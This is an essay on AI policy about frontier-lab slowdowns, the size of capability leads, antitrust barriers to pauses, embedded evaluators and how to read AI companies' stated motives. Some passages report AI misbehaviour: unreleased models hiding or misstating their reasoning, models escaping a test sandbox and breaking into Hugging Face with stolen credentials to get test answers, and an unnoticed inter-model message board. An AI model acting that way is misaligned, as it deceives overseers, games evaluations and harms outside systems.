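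The academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, consider both fears legitimate but reject the choice between them. They don't think open weights alone can solve the problem. Training a frontier model costs too much for anyone to give it away reliably, and there is no known way to enforce safeguards once the weights are public. A government that restricted Fable despite its safeguards would hardly allow anyone to publish an equally capable model without them. Weaker open models are safer, but releasing them leaves the strongest models with whoever controls them now.

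Asawa and Gonzalez want to spread knowledge of how frontier models work. Nearly everyone who has that knowledge works for a company that makes the models, so lawmakers have to take advice from the firms they are trying to regulate. Outside evaluators can give only limited help, because the companies decide what they may see and publish. Asawa and Gonzalez propose new public-interest institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, where independent scientists could work on frontier AI and examine companies' models from the inside under secure conditions. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help to decide whether it is safe.

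Konwinski proposes something similar, a "research commons" with access to the best models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He commented on a draft of Asawa and Gonzalez's essay, so their agreement isn't surprising. He concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push it towards ideas those companies had overlooked.

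These institutions would not give the public control of the strongest AI, and most people would still depend on a provider for access. But they could make a vote on AI worth more, because legislators could consult people who did not work for OpenAI or Anthropic. The harder problem is keeping them independent. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that their plan resembles the early frontier laboratories, which had much the same aims but needed so much money that they had to take on investors. They think permanent public backing would prevent this from happening again. That backing would also give governments a good deal of influence over the institutions, which would worry anyone who fears governments more than companies.

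### When a model is too dangerous to release

Three days before Altman published the ring post, Anthropic decided to release its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of technology and security firms because it feared that the model could make large cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said that the model had found serious flaws "in every major operating system and web browser" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

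The programme, called Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

People who had never heard of Mythos benefited when a partner repaired software they used. They shared in the benefits without having access, as Soares had recommended. But some large companies got a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors because Anthropic chose them.

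Anthropic eased the conflict between safety and access by finding a way to release most of what the model could do. Its Fable models are Mythos models with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work, and the public could use Fable 5 by June. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a difference that hardly anyone doing ordinary research would notice. Security teams and biologists who need the full model can apply to Anthropic, which still decides who qualifies.

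Releasing a model widely while blocking dangerous requests only works if the danger is confined to a few subjects and the safeguards hold. A model that deceives its users or escapes its developers' control is dangerous whatever its users ask for, so blocking questions about viruses would not be enough.

By November 2026 some of the people building the models thought that point had come. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely, and staff were discussing whether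 to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Most of the sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure the gap, but some of its effects are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

A gap between internal and public models isn't new, since every company tests a model before selling it. What acceleration does is widen it. If the best internal model improves at rate *v* and the public gets each model after a delay *L*, then the public is behind by

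*v* × *L*

If development goes twice as fast, a company has to release its models in half the time to keep the public's models from falling further behind its internal ones. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so this is already a practical problem. Safety testing would also have to take half as long, while the models are becoming harder to test.

Early release can spread power as long as each new model is safe enough to release soon after training. OpenAI's argument is weakest when a model isn't, because faster development then puts the company further ahead of everyone else, even if nobody there wants that. The company can then use its internal models to speed up its research again.

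OpenAI allowed for this possibility in 2023, when it promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of continuous deployment outweighed the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The promise had no date or threshold, but OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, so it has begun to act on the worry.

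Slower releases make the public safer from a dangerous model, but they don't give the public any control over the people who already have one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Some insiders want the strongest AI to stay inside the companies and outsiders to get products for business, science or mathematics that draw on it. People could benefit a great deal from these products, but they would depend on a few companies for nearly everything the best AI could do. Altman warned about this future in *Our principles*.

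Others told Mills that companies should stop training new models. A company that did so would not have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and keeping it for its own staff, but a rival that kept training would soon face that choice.

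## Whether slowing down would spread power or concentrate it

When one company stops training, its rivals can carry on, so the main proposals of 2026 were for several developers to slow down together. People who worry about concentrated power disagree about whether this would help.

One argument is that speed concentrates power. The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters, and courts and legislatures do not speed up to match. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

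The opposing argument is that a slowdown would keep today's leading AI developers in front. Smaller firms would struggle to meet the rules, and somebody would need the power to stop others from training large models.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Capability can be measured in units, each equal to one month of progress at the original pace. If two developers each gain one unit a month and one is four months ahead, the leader is four units ahead.

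Now suppose that a developer's pace triples once its own models can do much of the research. The leader reaches that point four months before its rival and gains 12 units in the meantime. The rival is still four months behind, but both developers now make as much progress in four months as they used to make in a year. The gap in capability grows with the pace, just as it does between a company's internal models and its public ones.

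Extra speed widens the gap when it comes from models that only the leader has. Anthropic may be in this position, since METR attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI. If both developers instead tripled their pace on the same day, perhaps because better chips reached them together, the gap would stay at four units and the rival could cover it in 40 days.

The economist Samuel Hammond makes a far more extreme prediction in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Once AI research is fully automated, he expects a jump as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, where such jumps used to take three to six months. A four-month lead would then amount to about 120 of these jumps instead of one. Bottlenecks could keep progress well below this rate. Anthropic reports that human code review already delays its other work.

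Slowing down changes the gap too. If the leader alone halves its pace for a year, it gains six units while its rival gains 12. The rival overtakes the leader after eight months and finishes the year two months ahead. This assumes the rival can keep up its speed without a better model to copy. A rival that relied heavily on distillation would slow down as well.

The leader also keeps more of its lead if the rival slows down too. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that when one laboratory stops, others can stop more easily. If the rival in the example halved its own pace after four months, the leader would end the year two months ahead. The leader would fall behind only if the rival waited more than eight months.

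| What happens | Gap afterwards, in months of earlier progress | Time the developer behind needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 4 months |
| Each triples its pace once its own models are good enough | 12 | 4 months |
| The leader alone halves its pace for a year | 2, with the former rival in front | 2 months at the normal pace |
| Both halve their pace on the same day | 4 | 8 months |
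| Each halves its pace on reaching the same capability | 2 | 4 months |

If two AI developers halve their pace on the same day, the capability gap between them stays the same, but the follower takes twice as long to reach the leader's current level. That gives legislators and safety researchers more time to respond to what the leader has built. It also gives the leader sole access to it for twice as long, which would help anyone planning to use it to seize power.

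A limit that starts at a given level of capability narrows the gap, because the leader reaches that level first and slows down while its rival is still moving at full speed. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has added only two units, so the gap has halved from four units to two.

Trailing firms gain most from a limit that applies only to the leaders. A firm a year behind would catch up in two years if it kept its pace while the leaders halved theirs, or in one year if they stopped. So whether a slowdown concentrates power depends mainly on who has to slow down, and also on whether the limit takes effect on a set date or at a set level of capability.

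### From Anthropic's offer to a statement by employees

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It said it was not pausing alone because that would only change which company was in front. Fortune (2026) stressed that the offer depended on well-funded laboratories in several countries accepting the same conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as extremely complex arms control.

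Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would be difficult to coordinate. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many other uses, and a developer that cheated while the others paused could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

In July, OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research system had broken out of a closed test environment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen login details and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI linked the break-in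 to its testing.

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research system, and later paused some of its other work. The company had also been training models for months with access to what was effectively a shared message board. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

Amodei thinks people may dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could hijack much of the internet's hardware to form a botnet. The incident is also relevant to the danger of people misusing AI to gain power, because a company that overlooks its models' message board for months might also overlook an employee who deliberately used such models to attack someone else's computers.

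On 28 July, soon after the disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

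A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who would resign from Anthropic in September. About 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

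OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which was easy to endorse partly because its wording was vague. Soares objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that sometimes escape their test environments or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, since a blunter statement would have had fewer signatures.

The slowdown the signatories have in mind may also be milder than people outside the industry expect. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". In the earlier example, if pacing meant that speed doubled instead of tripling, a four-month lead would be worth eight months of progress at the earlier rate. That is less than the 12 months it would be worth without pacing,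 but still twice the present gap.

### Amodei's three steps and what followed

Amodei published his call to slow down in September. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong, he argued, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

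His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in this order.

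*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman went a little further, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

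None of this specified how much development would slow. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how far the companies would go. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Altman's promise about evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to check, but evaluators alone do not slow development.

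In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, only two of which would restrict how fast companies may develop AI. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### A freeze, and for whom

Critics call this kind of plan a freeze because whoever is ahead when the limits begin stays ahead. Amodei's own pitch partly supports this criticism, since he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company will more readily accept a limit that preserves its position, but anyone who thinks the leading companies already have too much power will like the limit less for the same reason.

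The objection is weaker if the alternative to a freeze is rapid acceleration. In the example, a freeze would keep the gap between the two developers at four units, while letting both speed up as their models improved increased it to 12. A freeze would concentrate power more than a market in which AI improved slowly and rivals caught up by themselves, but probably less than an industry in which the leader's models were doing most of its research.

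Smaller firms also complain that rules cost them a larger share of their revenue. If the required reports, audits and staff cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of it.

Anthropic has proposed a regulatory framework intended to avoid this. As The Decoder describes it, the obligations apply only to developers above certain thresholds, initially including one for computing power. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious incidents within 15 days.

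A start-up below the thresholds would be free to catch up. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capability. This makes sense for safety, and in the example a limit based on capability halves the leader's advantage. Criteria based on capability could also put a small firm with a clever method under the same rules as Google.

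Whether a slowdown spreads power depends as much on what happens to the followers as on the limits on the leaders. Anthropic responded to an open letter defending open weights by denying that it had ever advocated a ban on them, as Willison notes, but it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Distillation helps weaker developers catch up. If the leaders slowed down and the crackdown slowed everyone else, the ranking of developers would stay much as it is, though neither measure would have this effect alone. There is still a good case for the crackdown, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

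Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. By January, critics were accusing Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Karpf's more precise version of the charge is that Amodei consistently wants regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

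Amodei mentions the accusation but answers it only by insisting that Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit. He could also point out that someone who found that voluntary testing works would naturally propose making it compulsory. The rule could benefit both the public and Anthropic, so Anthropic's advantage doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

A more useful test is how much a proposal would add to the burdens Anthropic already bears. Compulsory evaluators would add very little, but a real speed limit on recursive self-improvement would add a lot, because AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research so much. Even so, a limit that slowed all its competitors equally would protect its position. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. She thinks the commission could do more to hold AI companies liable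 for harm. Liability would depend on the damage a company did, so any one company would find it harder to design the rules in its own favour.

### When a pause looks like a cartel

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors not to develop and release products.

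Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

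The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. They could also all hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

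Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would all make a pause more likely to hold. They would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

People who fear concentrated power have reasons to want competition law both relaxed and enforced. It may block a slowdown that would keep the leader from pulling away, but it also stops a few very large firms from arranging the market among themselves. Ordinary collusion is a real danger. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If customers don't need much bigger models, all the developers could save money by agreeing not to build them, whatever they thought about safety.

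Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate. Hammond suggests an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve cooperation between companies and gives them some protection from that law. A consortium would share safety practices, pay for independent tests and enforce coordinated delays. The agreement could be set up quickly, but it would leave most of the details to the companies and the president.

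Felstead considers the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term, to be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability. The companies would not need an exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A law would also be clearly better than an exemption for spreading power, because legislators would set the terms in public and could change them later.

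### Outsiders at the next desk

A shared slowdown works only if each developer can tell whether the others are keeping to it. The main job of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan is to verify this. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

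Karpf thinks the comparison fails because banks accept supervisors only when governments force them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that, $80,000, to do similar work alongside Anthropic's staff would sooner or later apply for a job there. If evaluators' pay were raised to match, Karpf expects the money would come from funders with a large stake in the company. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

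He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check of its computing power partway through supports this.

Anthropic's framework addresses part of the problem. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators could still hope for a later job with the developer, although a waiting period before such moves could prevent this.

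Karpf is right that evaluators without legal backing cannot force a company to do anything, but they may not need to if their main purpose is to support an agreement between rivals. Suppose evaluators at OpenAI reported that it had secretly returned to full speed. Anthropic and Google could respond by speeding up again, and knowing this would give OpenAI a reason to keep its word. This would work only if the evaluators were honest and the company could not send them away when they found something.

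The evaluators would also gain some power. An organisation with staff inside every frontier developer would know more about the state of AI than any government does, and spies would have good reason to target it.

### Who would enforce a limit

Joe Carlsmith, who signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee, has a toy model in which safety depends partly on developers' restraint. Restraint makes an accident less likely, but someone has to be able to impose it on developers who don't want it. An organisation with that power could also stop a company because it disliked the owner, or quietly let a company it favoured continue.

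The constitution that Carlsmith and Askell wrote for Claude gives it tests that also apply to such an organisation: whether people gained power through a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they act openly. The American government did badly on openness in the summer of 2026. Nolan describes the administration as restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Giving the same officials authority over training, on the same terms, would concentrate power further.

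Some supporters of pacing share the worry. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". A temporary limit can easily become permanent if nobody specifies in advance what would end it, and the companies it protects might not object.

Mowshowitz accepts that pacing gives some group a way to steer, and that this is a reason to worry. But he doesn't think denying everyone this power would leave everyone free. If the top laboratory were many model generations ahead of the next, and its systems outperformed people at everything, that laboratory or its systems would do the steering. Hammond argues that liberalism began when people accepted a higher authority to keep them from killing each other.

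How convincing this is depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. If AI will improve in Hammond's daily jumps, courts and competitors won't stop the leader, and an enforcer with clear limits on its own power is less dangerous than an unchecked leader. If progress stays gradual enough for rivals to catch up, the enforcer is harder to justify.

The choice of rule also affects how much discretion the enforcer gets. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and plans for AI, has considered requiring developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for alignment and safety work. If the minimum were 25%, each developer would lose the same proportion of its capacity for other research, so their ranking would probably stay the same. But an inspector could check compliance largely by counting the computing power set aside.

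Another of the group's options is to require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before a developer may continue. This would hold back the developers that are worst at safety, whatever their rank, so a careful company in fifth place might overtake a reckless one in first. That makes it more likely than the previous option to change the ranking, but officials could also abuse it more easily, because somebody would have to decide which arguments were good enough.

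No American enforcer could control Chinese developers. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept their pace while American companies halved theirs, the Chinese developers would catch up in a year. Amodei therefore wants Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. If the controls halved China's pace as well, American companies would keep the same lead, and Chinese developers would need a year instead of six months to cover that distance.

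Chinese officials would have little reason to help enforce an arrangement that kept their companies in second place. They might be more willing to accept a limit that started at a given level of capability, because American companies would reach it first and have to slow down while Chinese ones were still catching up. For the same reason, an American government that wants to keep its lead would find such a limit hard to accept.

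## What a public statement can show about a motive

Nobody yet has the power to enforce a shared slowdown, so much depends on what AI companies choose to do. Their leaders have written at length about their fears and intentions, but when a company's actions don't match its leaders' words, there can be several explanations.

### Five explanations

Suppose the head of an AI company warns that AI could put too much power in a few hands, and a month later the company releases its most capable model so far. One explanation is that the executive lied about being worried. Another is that the worry is real but matters less to the executive than revenue or being first. Similarly, people can sincerely worry about climate change and still fly abroad every summer because the holiday matters more to them.

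A person can also reason towards a convenient belief without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories for beliefs and rules that support it. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't realise that a different wish would have led them to different ones. They still need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. A founder who wants to run an AI laboratory may therefore find it hard to believe that AI is harmless, but easier to believe that one more careful laboratory would barely speed up the race, an estimate nobody can check.

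Self-serving reasoning is hard to detect even in a laboratory. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret every experiment offered as evidence of it, by arguing that the subjects may have reached the flattering conclusion only because their existing beliefs made it seem more plausible. Someone reading a chief executive's essay has much less evidence than those psychologists had.

The gap may also lie in how the organisation works rather than in anyone's motives. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes organisations that adopt the policies and departments society expects of them but keep these separate from the daily work, which it calls decoupling. In its examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Nobody has to be lying for this to happen, since the staff assume that everyone is acting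 in good faith and often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are difficult to evaluate. An AI company can measure a model's programming skill within days, but it has no comparable measure of whether the model is aligned. By this reasoning, the company's policy could drift from its practice much more easily in safety than in capabilities. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection. Anthropic fits this only partly, since it opened itself to inspection by METR but dropped one of the planned checks.

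Finally, the head of the company may believe the warning, give it priority over other goals, and think that moving fast is the best response. The arguments about worse rivals, careful leaders and wide release all describe plans to address the danger by moving fast.

Different evidence would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lying | Leaders express the same fear in private, with no audience to impress |
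| Real concern that ranks below other aims | The company gives up something large for the sake of the concern |
| Self-serving reasoning | Leaders change course when the evidence turns against their plan |
| A policy detached from daily work | The policy stops a project that staff wanted to continue |
| A sincere plan that requires speed | The company hurries even where the plan gives it no reason to |

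The public warning itself is missing from the right-hand column because all five explanations predict it.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, but such a statement can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on what the sender reports. Unless their interests coincide, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that range gets broader as their interests diverge.

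In a simple example, the danger from AI falls somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A government wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A company that knows the danger wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter, because they would hurt its rivals more than the company itself. The government can't trust a precise figure from the company, which would add 0.1 to the true level.

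But the company can credibly say "moderate" when the danger is below 0.3 and "severe" when it is above. The government then sets the rules at the midpoint of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the company would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misuse either word. The government learns which range the danger is in, but "severe" covers 70% of the scale. If the company wanted rules 0.25 or more above the danger level, no choice of words would be credible and the government would learn nothing.

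Statements about one's own motives are less informative. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes, in which a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything and one whose interests are exactly opposed can convey nothing useful. An AI company wants the public to trust it whether it cares most about power, safety or profit. If one statement earned more trust than the others, companies with any of these motives would make it, so it would not show which motive a company had.

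Real people are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), senders revealed less as their interests moved away from the receivers', as predicted, but they consistently revealed more than predicted. This is a reason to give a warning a little extra weight, though lawyers and communications staff may vet a public warning, unlike the messages in a laboratory.

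### What makes an act informative

Observers can learn more from acts than from words, but not simply because acts are expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In a version of his example, a more productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive one 1. Each unit of education costs the more productive worker 0.5 and the less productive one 1, in effort as well as money.

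Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs the more productive worker 0.75, leaving 1.25, which is more than 1, so that worker studies. It would cost the less productive worker 1.5, leaving only 0.5, so that worker doesn't. Employers can then tell the two apart by their education, even if it teaches nothing. If it cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart.

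A 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI takes about as long to write whatever the author's motive, so it fails Spence's test. Spence also noted that an act can signal one quality but not another. A company that delays a model to protect people from hackers shows some concern about misuse, but the delay reveals very little about whether it would give up control to keep power spread out.

The difference between words and costly acts can be put in numbers. An observer thinks it equally likely that a company puts its concern about power first or puts profit first. A company of the first kind would publish a warning with probability 0.9, and one of the second kind with probability 0.8. After reading the warning, the observer should put the chance that concern comes first at

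0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose that the company gives up a large contract rather than help someone escape checks on their power. If the probabilities of this are 0.5 and 0.1, the chance rises from one half to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result depends on the ratio between them. Ten warnings would raise the chance only to about 0.76 even if each were independent evidence, and they aren't independent, because a company that has decided to sound worried will probably do so again. Passing up an opportunity for the costly act would lower the chance from one half to about 0.36.

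The same arithmetic helps explain why these warnings rarely change readers' minds. Karpf remarked that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because people who think he is the good one will see responsible leadership and people who think he is a huckster will see more huckstering. With the probabilities above, a warning would move a reader from 90% to 91% sure of a company's concern, or from 10% to 11%.

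Some acts change what a person will want to do later, whatever they reveal about motives now. Thomas Schelling (1980) described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller can believe his refusal without judging his character. The commitment could still fail if the third party released him from the bet in exchange for a small share of the gain.

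Schelling thought that people can also pledge their reputations, but only if others can see both the promise and the outcome. The terms should leave as little as possible to judgement. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's programme of aid to post-war Europe, said it would give larger sums to countries with especially sound policies and smaller sums to others. But it had not set the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or lowered any country's aid.

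Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This statement has a similar weakness, since only Anthropic can say what it believes. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if other leading developers did the same is more definite. But the others have not slowed down, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do.

### Warnings and share offerings

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June 2026. On 4 June it called for a way to slow or pause frontier development, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. Amodei asked for binding rules in another essay, published on 10 June. OpenAI filed on 8 June, the same day Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow AI down. The Next Web asked both companies about the tension between their warnings and their new models, and neither replied.

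Critics of Anthropic emphasized these dates. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that safety sets Anthropic's brand apart, so stressing it just before a share offering makes commercial sense. The figures Anthropic used to show that the danger was close also showed investors how advanced its technology was. The paper added that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now favoured one, with his company valued at nearly $1 trillion.

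The timing of a warning is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. If a company published a warning about once a month on random dates, the chance that at least one fell within a week of a given filing would be about 37%. Critics can also point to funding rounds and product launches, which makes a coincidence more likely. Quartz said that Amodei's January essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. Anthropic updates its products so often that almost anything it publishes could draw the same criticism.

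The essay came out about four months before the filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought it was worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. The June paper relied on figures from May, so Anthropic could not have published it in that form much earlier. Amodei has since explained why he thought a pause was premature in 2023. None of this rules out a commercial motive, since the company could have waited until after the share sale.

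The warnings can be read as marketing, as an attempt at regulatory capture, or as sincere concern. The table shows what one would expect under each reading.

| What the company does | Marketing | Regulatory capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes warnings near a share offering | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it warns often |
| Asks for rules that bind every developer | Possibly | Yes, if it already meets them | Yes |
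| Declines to pause alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it fears who would overtake it |
| Keeps warning when this costs it customers or official favour | No | Only while the rules seem worth the price | Yes |
| Supports a rule that would cost it more than its rivals | No | No | Yes, if the rule would work |

The first three rows cover most of what the public saw in June, and the readings barely differ on them.

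Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, saw it as an attempt to hold back cheaper open models with the government's help. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to stop its competitors from advancing. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and has published similar warnings, so if a commercial interest discredited a speaker, it would discredit him too.

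A company that was only marketing its AI would presumably exaggerate how quickly the AI was improving. But in August, as the share offering approached, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, although it privately thought it plausible that it had. This doesn't fit well with the view that Anthropic was only marketing. It also doesn't fit well with the view that its concern was sincere, because a company worried about runaway progress ought to report early signs of it prominently.

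In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company's position could therefore hurt its business. But Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) explains that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. A company that cared only about profit would have had to disclose the same risk, so the warning is not clearly better evidence of motive than the essays. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year is more informative, because the company stood to lose actual business.

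### More than one motive

Karpf believes Amodei's stated concern is genuine, which he would not grant to Altman or Musk, but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the share offering.

This is the second of the five explanations, and it is plausible, but the share offering doesn't establish it. The offering raised $81.3 billion for Anthropic, and someone with a sincere plan to stay at the frontier would also want that money to buy chips. Delaying the offering would have been a costly act in Spence's sense only if a delay would have served Amodei's stated aims, and people who accept his plan would deny that.

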